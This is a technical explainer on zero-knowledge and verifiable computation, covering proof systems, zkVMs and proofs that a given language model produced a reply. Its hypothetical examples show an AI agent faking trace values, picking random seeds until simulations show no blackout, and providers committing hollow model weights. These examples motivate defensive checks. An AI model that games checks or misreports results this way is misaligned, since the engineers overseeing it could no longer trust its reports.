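*ShadowPath* (2026), a system for checking whether a digital credential is still valid, compares Groth16 and PLONK on the same circuit. For hash-based and sum-check systems, Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* compares six systems that prove runs of ordinary programs. Five are STARKs, including two from Starknet's own developer, and the sixth, Jolt, builds on sum-check. The proof sizes below are for the smallest run in that comparison.

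| Family | Proof size | Verifier time | Prover cost | Trusted setup | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 484 bytes | 7.6 ms | 2.1 s for the ShadowPath circuit | One per circuit | No |
| PLONK with KZG | 1,352 bytes | 9.6 ms | 25.6 s for the same circuit | One for all circuits up to a set size | No |
| STARKs | 126 kB to 1.7 MB | 10 to 414 ms | Mostly hashing and evaluating polynomials | None | Probably |
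| Sum-check systems (Spartan, Jolt) | 188 kB for Jolt | 53 to 104 ms for Jolt | Proportional to circuit size, plus the commitment | Depends on the commitment | Depends on the commitment |

Only the first two rows measure the same task. Proof sizes also vary with the program and the security target. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025), for example, reports 68,564 bytes for a STARK and 384 for Groth16. On most of the machines tested, the shorter Groth16 proof took longer to check because pairings are slower to compute than hashes. On a laptop, all these verifier times are negligible and a one-megabyte proof is easy to handle, so an engineer would do better to choose by how much computation the prover needs and which assumptions she is willing to accept. Very short proofs matter more on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store and check each one.

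### Proofs of proofs

If the prover stores just one 16-byte number for each of the 3.6 × 10¹² steps in the hour-long simulation, its table takes 58 terabytes. With recursion, the prover can instead prove the run in pieces.

The prover cuts the run into 360,000 segments of ten million steps each. For each segment, it proves a statement such as "the state with hash h₀ leads to the state with hash h₁", using a table of only 160 megabytes per column. Different machines can prove different segments at the same time. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can also prove that it knows valid proofs that h₀ leads to h₁ and that h₁ leads to h₂. This new proof shows that h₀ leads to h₂. Merging the proofs in pairs gives a single proof after 19 levels, and the engineer checks only that one.

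Each merge adds work for the prover. If checking a proof takes a million steps, the prover has to prove two million steps per merge, so 360,000 merges add about 20% to the total. With segments of one million steps, merging would add 200%. The segments should therefore be much longer than the verifier's computation, but small enough to fit into memory.

The last step can also switch to a different kind of proof. A prover can make large, fast STARK proofs for the segments and then use Groth16 to prove that it has a valid STARK. The result is only a few hundred bytes long, but it again depends on a trusted setup and would not be secure against a quantum computer. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out such wrappers in its requirements for proving Ethereum's blocks in real time, and asked for proofs under 300 KiB without them. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, phased in these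 requirements, with 100 bits of proven security and proofs of at most 600 KiB due by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits and at most 300 KiB due by the end of that year. The foundation later moved the second deadline to early December.

Every merge has to check that the pieces fit together. If it failed to compare the two copies of h₁, the agent could join a valid proof of the start of one run to a valid proof of the end of another. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) warn that each component may be sound on its own while the assumptions that connect them often remain unstated, and they ask developers for a written argument that covers the whole system. Auditors have to examine these connections too. The first phase of zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026), which covered the proof system and its recursive verifier, took two consultants four weeks.

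The theory of recursive proofs also has gaps. The outer proof must show that the prover *knows* an inner proof, not just that one exists, because some false statements also have proofs that the verifier would accept. The usual security argument extracts the inner proofs level by level. The computation this requires can multiply at every level, so the argument may give no useful bound for deep recursion. The outer proof must also represent the hash function as a concrete program, although the analysis of the inner proof treats it as a random function. Developers generally assume that neither problem leads to a practical attack.

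### Hiding the witness is optional

Many of these systems have "zk" in their names, for zero knowledge, meaning a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This secrecy does not affect whether the statement is true or how short the proof is. Kilian's original protocol included extra steps for secrecy, and Micali left them out as "irrelevant for our goals".

FRI on its own reveals some values of the prover's polynomials, which depend on the witness. To hide the witness, the prover adds random masks to the polynomials before committing to them. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) uses masks because its witness is a secret from which a wallet derives its keys. The paper proves that someone who knows only the public statement could simulate the challenges and opened values to within a statistical distance of 2⁻¹²²,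 so they reveal practically nothing about the secret.

The engineer already has the simulator and the scenarios, so the agent can save work by leaving out the masks. The masks would be necessary if the power company wanted to publish the proof for a regulator while keeping its network data confidential.

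## Proving that a program ran as claimed

An agent usually does its calculations in ordinary programs, while a SNARK needs equations over a finite field. Developers used to write those equations by hand for each program, which *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) calls hard and error-prone. The designers of a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, write equations once for the instructions of a simple processor, and those equations cover every program that runs on it. RISC Zero and SP1 are the most widely used zkVMs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) counts 1,314 projects for RISC Zero, 1,003 for SP1 and 90 for Jolt, which comes third.

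### From source code to a record of the run

The agent writes its program in a language such as Rust or C, and an ordinary compiler translates it into a simple instruction set, usually RISC-V. An emulator runs the compiled program and produces an execution trace, which records the registers and memory accesses at every step. The prover commits to this trace and proves that it obeys the rules of the machine. The proof covers the compiled program, so if the compiler mistranslates the source code, the agent proves that the wrong program ran.

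Suppose a program loads a demand of 9 units from memory address 20, adds a reserve of 5, stores the total, and loads it again for the next calculation. Registers A and B start at 0, and the table shows their values after each step.

| Step | Instruction | A | B | Memory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A from address 20 | 9 | 0 | Reads 9 |
| 2 | Add 5 to A | 14 | 0 | None |
| 3 | Store A at address 20 | 14 | 0 | Writes 14 |
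| 4 | Load B from address 20 | 14 | 14 | Reads 14 |

Each rule of the machine becomes an expression that must equal zero. If A is the register's value before the step and A′ its value afterwards, the rule for adding a constant k is

s · (A′ − A − k) = 0,

where s is 1 in rows that contain this instruction and 0 in all others, so that the rule has no effect there. Similar equations state that the other registers keep their values and that the program moves on to the right instruction.

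If the agent enters 13 in step 2 and uses 13 from then on, the later steps are consistent with the false value, but this equation fails because 13 − 9 − 5 is −1. The agent could make the row satisfy its equation by changing the instruction in step 2 to "Add 4 to A". To prevent this, every row must also match the compiled program, a fixed table that lists the instruction at each position, and "Add 4 to A" isn't in that table.

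### Checking the memory

A third lie passes both of these checks. The agent claims that step 4 read 9, the old value, and enters 9 in B. Each row follows its instruction, and the program is the right one. Catching the lie requires comparing step 4 with step 3, and in a real run the two could be billions of steps apart.

One remedy is to keep a list of entries, each with an address, a value and a step number. Every memory access removes the current entry for its address and adds a new one.

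| Step | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (20, 9, 0) |
| 1 | (20, 9, 0) | (20, 9, 1) |
| 3 | (20, 9, 1) | (20, 14, 3) |
| 4 | (20, 14, 3) | (20, 14, 4) |
| End | (20, 14, 4) | – |

In an honest run, both columns contain the same entries. To claim that step 4 read 9, the agent has to remove an entry with the value 9, but steps 1 and 3 have already removed the only two such entries. If it removes (20, 9, 1) again, adds (20, 9, 4), and removes that at the end, then the removed entries include (20, 9, 1) twice and omit (20, 14, 3), so the columns differ. The agent must also show that each removed entry is older than the access that removes it. Otherwise a load could return a value that the program hasn't stored yet.

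To compare the columns without going through them, the verifier picks random numbers α and γ after the agent has committed to the trace. Each entry (a, v, t) becomes the number a + αv + α²t. The prover must show that subtracting each number from γ and multiplying the results gives the same product for both columns. In the field of 101 elements, with α = 10 and γ = 2, the added entries in the false run become 9, 8, 56 and 5, and the removed ones become 9, 8, 8 and 5. The products are 37 and 49, so the verifier rejects. The entries don't need to be sorted, because their order doesn't affect the product. In a large field, two lists that differ in more than order almost never give the same product, for the same reason that two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point.

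Jolt now uses a method called Twist, which builds on sum-check and avoids these long products. a16z crypto, the investment firm whose researchers develop Jolt, reports in *Introducing Twist and Shout* that Twist and a companion method for lookups together make the prover three times as fast.

### Looking up the answer

Addition takes one equation, but other instructions are awkward to express in this way. Bitwise AND, for example, compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. 11 AND 6 is 2, because 1011 and 0110 have a 1 in common only in the second place from the right. Arun, Setty and Thaler, in *Jolt*, proposed looking up the result of each instruction in a table instead. For two 64-bit inputs, the table has 2¹²⁸ entries, which nobody could ever write down. But it also has a short formula,

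x AND y = Σᵢ 2ⁱ · xᵢ · yᵢ,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the binary digits of the inputs. The sum has 64 terms, and it is the multilinear extension of the whole table, so a verifier can evaluate it at the random point where sum-check ends. Jolt originally split each lookup into several lookups in smaller tables, as Kwan, Dao and Thaler (2024), in *Verifying Jolt zkVM Lookup Semantics*, describe. The current version evaluates the extension directly.

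Jolt's prover supplies the answer to a division as a hint, and the machine checks it by multiplying. To divide 47 by 5, the prover supplies the quotient 9 and the remainder 2. The machine checks that 9 · 5 + 2 = 47 and that 2 is less than 5. Without the second check, a quotient of 8 and a remainder of 7 would also pass.

For heavily used operations such as hashing, zkVMs have precompiles, which are hand-optimised sets of equations that replace thousands of instructions.

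### What a proof costs

Proving time depends mainly on how many instructions the program executes. Gassmann and colleagues timed 58 programs on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card. Without compiler optimisation, the median proof took 3.8 seconds with RISC Zero and 1.9 with SP1. The means were 61 and 8.9 seconds, because a few programs took far longer than the rest, up to 35 minutes with RISC Zero. Standard compiler settings shorten proving by more than 40%, although they were designed for other hardware. Replacing a division with a series of shifts and additions, for example, made one test program 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor but made proving 40% slower on RISC Zero, where a division takes about as long to prove as any other instruction.

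Most published speeds come from developers. The Jolt figures below are from a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*. Those for the H100, a data-centre graphics processor, are from ZKsync, which makes Airbender. The slowest speed comes from *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), which proved one round of an evolutionary search on a small laptop. The slowdown is relative to one processor core executing a billion instructions per second.

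| System | Hardware | Cycles proved per second | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero (2026) | MacBook Air, 8 GB | 4,800 | 210,000 | Users |
| Jolt (2025) | MacBook | Over 500,000 | Under 2,000 | Its developers |
| Jolt (2025) | 32-core processor | Over 1 million | Under 1,000 | Its developers |
| RISC Zero (2025) | H100 | 1.1 million | 910 | A competitor |
| SP1 Turbo (2025) | H100 | 3.45 million | 290 | A competitor |
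| Airbender (2025) | H100 | 21.8 million | 46 | Its developers |

The last column understates the overhead of proving because it compares a whole machine with a single core. Counted in core-hours, Jolt's overhead on the 32-core processor is about 32,000. That is still far below the eight to nine orders of magnitude that a16z crypto's *Building Jolt* gave for zkVMs in 2024. The H100 speeds also leave out the recursion that joins the pieces of a long run. With recursion included, Airbender's lead over SP1 drops from a factor of six to between 2.5 and 4.

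How the systems compare also depends on the task. In Starknet's tests without a graphics card, SP1 took 4.7 times as long as Jolt for a short calculation but 2.7 times as long for one with four times as many iterations. SP1's time included merging its pieces into a single proof.

Checking a proof takes little computation in any of these systems. The laptop took half an hour to produce a 223-kilobyte proof, which takes 12 milliseconds to check. Compressing the proof to 260 bytes took another three minutes and reduced the checking time to 3 milliseconds.

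Memory limits how much a prover can handle at once. In 2025, Jolt needed about 700 MB per million cycles, according to *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown* by Georghiades and Milson. At that rate, 16 GB covers 23 million cycles, or about a fortieth of a second of ordinary computing. RISC Zero and SP1 therefore split long runs into segments and join the proofs by recursion. When a compiler change caused SP1 to split one program into 20 segments instead of 16, proving took 27% longer.

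### Ethereum's blocks

The most demanding regular workload for zkVMs is the Ethereum blockchain. It adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and every node repeats all the computation in the block. If thousands of nodes checked one proof instead, proving a block might be worthwhile even if it took 1,000 times as much computation as running it.

The Ethereum Foundation wants provers to finish 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, so that people can run them at home (Gold, 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*). In May 2025, SP1's developer Succinct needed 200 RTX 4090 cards to prove 93% of blocks in time, as The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports. Later that year, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reported 99.7% with 16 of the newer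 RTX 5090s. By July 2026, the zkVM OpenVM needed only four RTX 5090s to prove blocks in 5.0 seconds on average, and 99% of them within 9.7 seconds (Sun, 2026, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*). At the rated 575 watts per card, the four cards use about 3 watt-hours for an average proof.

These are developers' own results, and Sun advises against using this preview version in production. Ethproofs (2025), the foundation's public dashboard, shows the same trend across teams. Between January and December 2025, the average proving time fell from 16 minutes 44 seconds to 15.9 seconds, partly because teams moved from single cards to clusters. The average cost fell from $1.69 to about 4 cents.

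Averages hide the difficult blocks, and an attacker could construct blocks that are quick to run but slow to prove. Ethproofs plans to collect the blocks that several of the fastest provers fail to prove within 8 seconds. Ethereum's nodes don't yet rely on the proofs. By October 2026, a trial on a test network had produced more than 36,000 proofs in six to seven seconds each, but the researcher in charge told validators to keep executing the blocks themselves (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026). Gold proposes that nodes eventually check about three proofs per block, each from a different zkVM running a different implementation of Ethereum's rules, in case one of them has a bug.

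### Which computations fit

Ethereum suits a zkVM because its rules use only integers and always give the same result for the same input. The prover also receives everything it needs in one package, as MPost's *Ethereum Plans Major Shift To Zero‑Knowledge Proofs For Block Validation In 2026* (2026) describes. The power company's billing has the same properties. If the monthly run takes a billion cycles, SP1 could prove it on an H100 in about five minutes, not counting recursion. At the same speed, proving one hour-long storm simulation would take 12 days, and proving all million would take about 33,000 years on one card, far more computation than rerunning them.

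The simulations would probably take even longer than that, because they use floating-point numbers (numbers with a limited number of digits and a movable decimal point). The zkVMs above have no instructions for these and imitate each operation with many integer instructions. In *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain*, evaluating the candidate investment portfolios took 17% of the time in an ordinary run but 74% of the cycles in the zkVM. The ratio of evaluation to sorting, which only compares numbers, rose about 17-fold. Developers can rewrite a program to use integers, counting in thousandths for example, but this changes the rounding and may change the result. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose precompiles for floating-point arithmetic instead,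 but they have not yet measured how fast these would be.

Parallel hardware can add floating-point numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the result. Rounded to three significant digits at each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A prover that has to reproduce an earlier run exactly must therefore fix the order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6 to 8.2% to the time needed to train a mid-sized language model.

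Programs that need random numbers can compute them from a starting value, the seed. The evolutionary search does this and includes the generator's state in the hash that links one round to the next, so nobody can repeat a round until the result looks good. But participants still choose the first seed. An agent that chose its own seed could try thousands until it found a set of storms that causes no blackout, and then produce a valid proof of that run. The engineer should pick the seed herself, after the agent has committed to the program.

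A program in a zkVM can't fetch data from a network during a proved run. The agent downloads the data first and supplies it as input, and the statement being proved includes the data's hash. The proof doesn't show where the data came from, but if the source, such as a weather service, signs its records, the program can check the signature, which takes roughly 300,000 cycles in the Jolt zkVM.

Programs that use a lot of memory take longer to prove because RISC Zero takes about 1,130 cycles to move each one-kilobyte page in or out. Reading a gigabyte of weather records once would take 1.2 billion cycles, or 18 minutes on an H100, before any calculation. Committing to the records with a Merkle tree and opening only those the program uses is often better. Ethereum's package similarly leaves out the parts of the database that a block doesn't need.

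Often the agent can also run a heavy search or calculation on ordinary hardware and use the zkVM only to prove that a checker accepted the result, as Jolt does for a single division. For the product of two 10,000 × 10,000 integer matrices, Freivalds' check takes 3 × 10⁸ multiplications instead of 10¹². If the zkVM proves a million cycles per second and each multiplication takes one cycle, proving the check takes five minutes, compared with nearly 12 days for the full product. The check's random vector has to come from a hash of all three matrices, as in the Fiat–Shamir method.

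## Proving that a neural network produced an output

A language model is a program too, but a zkVM would take far too long to prove one of its runs. Processing 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) with a model of 32.5 billion weights takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. Even if Airbender handled one multiplication per cycle, at 21.8 million cycles per second on an H100, the proof would take ten weeks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. Nearly all of the multiplications are in matrix products, which sum-check can verify with little extra computation, so a prover designed for neural networks avoids most of the work a zkVM would do.

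### What the proof states

The statement has the form "the model with weights W, given the prompt x, produces the reply y." The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The provider publishes a commitment to them once, and every proof refers to that commitment, so the client doesn't need the weights to check a reply.

A client who pays for an expensive model can't tell from the text whether a cheaper one wrote it, or whether somebody with access to the server altered it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* points out that outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* paid particular attention to proving that a given model produced an output, which appears to be technically feasible and commercially useful. If the power company has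 approved one model for work on its grid, for example, the engineer would want to know that this model wrote the recommendation she received.

The proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer from the right model also passes. If the agent writes that none of the million scenarios ends in a blackout, the engineer learns only that the approved model produced this sentence in response to this prompt. She would need a separate proof that anyone ran the simulations.

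The statement must also cover how the provider picks each token. Many services pick at random from the likely continuations, and as with the storm simulations, the provider must not be able to choose the seed. Sable derives the seed by hashing a random number from the client together with the prompt and the commitment to the weights. The statement fixes when a reply may end, because otherwise the provider could cut a reply short and still prove it valid. The client must also see the entire prompt, including any instructions the provider adds before the client's text.

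### One layer in whole numbers

Sable's main test case is Qwen2.5-32B, a model with public weights. It represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers and passes these lists through 64 layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The prover already has the whole reply, so it can process all tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time.

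Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, and a tiny difference in rounding can change one token of the reply and, as a result, everything after it. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version that specifies exactly how every value is rounded. The weights become integers from −127 to 127. Before each matrix product, the model divides each token's numbers by a power of two and rounds them to integers in the same range, so the product is an exact sum of integers.

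One part of the feed-forward step multiplies a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix of token data by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix of weights, which takes 580 billion multiplications. Thaler's sum-check protocol for matrix products adds only about 160 million operations. It ends with a claim about one value of each matrix's extension. The prover proves the claim about the weights by opening the commitment to W, which ties the computation to this model. The claim about the token data becomes a claim about the previous step's output, so the proof works backwards from the reply to the prompt.

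The sums in the product are too large for the next step, so the model divides them by a power of two and rounds. As in Jolt, the prover supplies the result and the remainder as a hint. For 1,003 divided by 16, these are 63 and 3, and the rule to check is

1,003 + 8 = 16 · 63 + 3,

where adding 8, half the divisor, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The remainder must be between 0 and 15, and the prover shows this by looking it up in a table.

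Attention uses softmax, a function that turns scores into shares by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. Sum-check can't handle exponentials directly, so the prover looks them up too. Suppose a token's scores for three others are 30, 20 and 0, and the table contains 1,024 · e^(−x/10), rounded, for every distance x from the highest score.

| Score | Distance x | Table value | Share |
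|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1,024 | 70.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 377 | 26.0% |
| 0 | 30 | 51 | 3.5% |

If the three tokens have the values 10, 20 and 50, the result is (1,024 · 10 + 377 · 20 + 51 · 50) / 1,452, which rounds to 14. A prover could try to distort the shares by claiming a different highest score. If it claims 20, the distance for the score of 30 is −10, which isn't in the table. If it claims 40, it can't point to a token with that score.

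Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each list at a similar size, requires dividing by a square root. The sum under the root can be as large as half a billion, and a lookup table with that many rows would be unwieldy. Sable splits off a power of four and looks up only the leading digits. For example, 3,000,010 is 64 · 46,875 + 10, so its root is about 8 times the root of 46,875. A table with 49,152 rows covers all such cases.

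To prove that every looked-up value a₁, …, a_N really is in the table, the prover states how often it used each entry v. Call this number m(v). The verifier then checks, at a random point Z, that

1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = Σ_v m(v)/(Z − v).

With sum-check, the verifier doesn't have to go through all the fractions. A value outside the table adds a fraction on the left that usually has no counterpart on the right. But in a field with p elements, p copies of the same fraction add up to zero, so in the field of 101 elements, a prover could use a forbidden value 101 times without changing the sum. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements, and a run with 16,384 tokens involves 720 billion lookups, so a prover could cheat this way if the system tested all the lookups together. To prevent this, the system divides them into 726 chunks, each with fewer lookups than the field has elements,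 and tests every chunk.

### Results that wrap around the field

A false rounding can also satisfy its equation if the numbers are large enough to wrap around. Take the field of 101 elements and divide 20 by 4. The correct result is 5, since 20 + 2 = 4 · 5 + 2. But 4 · 30 + 3 is 123, which becomes 22 after subtracting 101, so the prover could also claim that the result is 30. To prevent this, the prover must show with another lookup that the result is within a limit, for example at most 20. The right-hand side then can't exceed 4 · 20 + 3 = 83, so it can't wrap around, and only the correct result satisfies the equation.

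Earlier systems avoided this problem by using fields with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, where no intermediate value comes close to wrapping around, but multiplication in those fields is much slower. Sable's field elements fit into a 32-bit machine word, so its designer had to derive a bound on the values at every step. A sum of 32,768 products of numbers up to 127 stays below 2²⁹, about a quarter of the size of the field. Attention sums can be longer, so Sable computes them in blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block's sum before adding it to the others.

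Without these bounds, the verifier can accept a forged proof. In one of Solberg's tests, a forged proof exploited wrapping in the normalisation step. The verifier rejected it, but accepted the same proof after Solberg removed the relevant bound from the prover and verifier.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, which uses sum-check for matrix products and lookups for the other steps. Its largest test took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues still described zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than running the model.

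Three newer systems appeared in 2026. DeepProve comes from the company Lagrange and several universities. Lagrange says the system first converts a model to integers and then proves each operation in turn. The DeepProve figures below come from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Its release included security proofs in Lean, which a later section examines. The third system is Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai.

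| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Prover overhead | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 | Thousands | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | – | 1,855 per minute | Several machines | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 and 24 processor cores | 72 to 94 | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
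| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 50 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 50 | 345.7 MiB | 40 s on one core |

The overheads of FlashProve and Sable have different baselines. Anthropic's baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for running models, processing prompts on eight H100s. Solberg's was an engine built for the integer model, and that engine processes prompts more slowly than standard software. Solberg also measured a standard 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B, which takes 0.46 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt on the same card. Against that baseline, Sable's 92.5 seconds would be an overhead of about 200 times.

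Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, but Sable's graphics card has 3.5 times as many cores. FlashProve's speed is in the same range as Sable's if we count only the weights each token uses, and its proofs also hide the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number, at 110 tokens per second.

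zkLLM's proofs are short because its commitments rely on elliptic curves, while FlashProve and Sable use hash-based commitments. Some developers report proofs that are both small and quick to check. dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by an individual developer, credits NanoZK with checking a layer in 24 milliseconds and with proofs about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an older general-purpose system. The company Attestable claims proofs of 4 to 8 MiB that take less than a second to check. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, it had published neither code nor a soundness analysis by August 2026, so outsiders can't confirm either figure.

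### The integer model is a different model

Sable proves what its integer version of Qwen2.5-32B computes, which differs slightly from what the original model computes. On Wikipedia text, Solberg found that the two versions gave the highest score to the same next token at 86.3% of positions, while a standard 8-bit version agreed with the original at 95.5%. The integer version correctly answered 81.8% of questions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. Using more precise numbers in the attention step would close about a third of the gap in predicting text, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

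FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A provider therefore can't generate replies with the original model and prove them afterwards. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have about a 0.1% chance of matching at every position, if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic scored 192 replies from a floating-point model, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

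The provider has to serve the integer model itself, and evaluators have to test that version. The integer model isn't necessarily slow. With 32 requests at once, Sable's engine generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version, though it takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal discussed in a later section, rejects this approach and asks for a commitment to the floating-point computation that the provider runs.

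FlashProve has other limits. The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages, while an agent's working context often runs to many thousands. By default, the proof checks only the single token that follows the given text. It shows that the committed model would have continued this text with this token, but another model could have written everything before it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply without measurably slowing the prover, which computes all positions anyway. However, this mode accepts tokens other than the model's first choice, which leaves some room to alter the reply. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

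Sable covers the full reply, including sampling and the stopping rule, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and half of the encoding is enough to reconstruct all the weights. A client could do this after about 19,000 proofs, which one graphics card produces in 20 days. This doesn't matter for Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights anyone can download, but a company with a secret model would gradually reveal the model's weights.

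### Who can afford the check

For a chatbot user, an 18.8 MB proof that takes 21 seconds to check is a lot for one reply. The text of a 1,024-token request takes up only a few kilobytes, so the proof is thousands of times larger than the text it covers. Checking 20 replies would mean downloading 376 MB and using a processor core for seven minutes.

The method is more practical for auditing a sample of requests. At FlashProve's measured speeds, proofs for 1,000 requests would take the provider 2.6 hours on one H100. The auditor would receive 19 GB of data and need about six core-hours to check it. To prove every request, a provider would need more than 70 times its present number of graphics cards. Each model also needs about 39 minutes of preparation, which the provider has to repeat after about 16 million requests.

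Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick takes 21 seconds, which is only about 16 times faster than rerunning the model on one processor core. The model does about 1.7 × 10¹³ multiplications for those tokens, and a core that does 50 billion per second would need five and a half minutes. For Sable's run with 4,096 tokens, rerunning the model would take 44 minutes by the same estimate, or 140 times the checking time, and the advantage grows with longer texts. For closed models like those FlashProve is meant for, the greater benefit is that the verifier doesn't need the weights, which the provider wouldn't share.

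If the model is public, the engineer can instead rent a graphics card, run Sable's integer version herself and compare the replies, since that version gives the same result on every machine. Solberg puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Running the model costs roughly 0.15 cents, about a fortieth to a fiftieth as much. The proof is cheaper overall only if several dozen people would otherwise repeat the run, or if the verifier has no access to a suitable machine.

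Recursion could make the proofs small enough for everyone. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a recursive system for a version of the DeepSeek model, with proofs whose size doesn't depend on the length of the computation. Recursion in Sable would mean proving a run of its verifier, which computes 4.2 million hash steps for a 4,096-token proof. At Solberg's measured 2.8 microseconds per step, checking the equations for those steps would add only about 12 seconds to the prover's time. This estimate excludes the time to commit to the additional data, which Solberg hasn't yet measured. The recursive system is also unfinished.

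### Weights that aren't a real model

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, which creates a problem that researchers raised in July 2026. If the proof shows only that the prover knows *some* weights with which the model turns prompt x into reply y, the prover can choose weights to fit the reply it wants. Such "hollow" weights satisfy the equations but don't belong to a model that anyone has trained.

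A prover can easily construct weights that produce a chosen output. A transformer layer adds its result to the numbers it receives, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. If the prover sets the weights in every layer to zero, the next token depends only on the current one, through the table that turns tokens into numbers and the matrix that turns those numbers into scores. The prover can fill in the table and matrix so that "no" follows the last token of the prompt, "blackouts" follows "no", and a full stop follows "blackouts". The proof is valid and the commitment is binding, even though the model was built only to output these three tokens.

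Fixing the commitment before the prompt arrives prevents this, because the prover doesn't yet know which reply the weights should produce. But it doesn't show that the weights are any good. A provider that advertises a model with 64 layers could commit to one with 20 real layers and 44 empty ones. FlashProve reveals a model's architecture but not its weights, so the architecture would still look as advertised.

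The commitment therefore needs a link to something people know about the model. For public weights, Solberg proposes a registry that publishes the commitment along with the model. Anyone can recompute the commitment from the downloaded weights, so clients don't have to trust the registry, but they must never take the commitment from the server making the claim. For secret weights, an inspector with access to them could recompute the commitment and vouch for it.

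Evaluators can also ask for a proof with each answer to their test questions. If the proofs are all valid under one commitment, the test results belong to the weights in that commitment, and a client can later check replies against the same commitment. A model with twenty real layers might do well enough on the tests, but the client would at least know how capable the committed model is. A provider could still commit to weights that behave differently on particular prompts outside the tests.

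A proof of training would show that the weights came from a stated procedure and dataset. The largest models with such proofs have about 13 billion weights, but those proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nobody has yet proved a complete training run of a large language model.

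## Cheaper checks: sampling, fingerprints and refereed disputes

Even the fastest full proof of a language model's reply takes at least 40 times as much computation as generating the reply. A company that accepts a weaker guarantee can use far less. It can check a random part of the computation, rerun the model and compare a few numbers, or hire two parties to do the same work and investigate only if their results differ.

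### Checking a random part of the run

If a fraction s of the steps in a run is bad, one random check misses the bad steps with probability 1 − s. So k independent checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The prover commits to the whole record before the verifier picks which steps to check, so it can't repair those steps afterward. If half the steps are bad, the verifier has a 99.9% chance of finding a bad one in ten random checks. That chance doesn't depend on the length of the run, which is why sampling can take so little computation.

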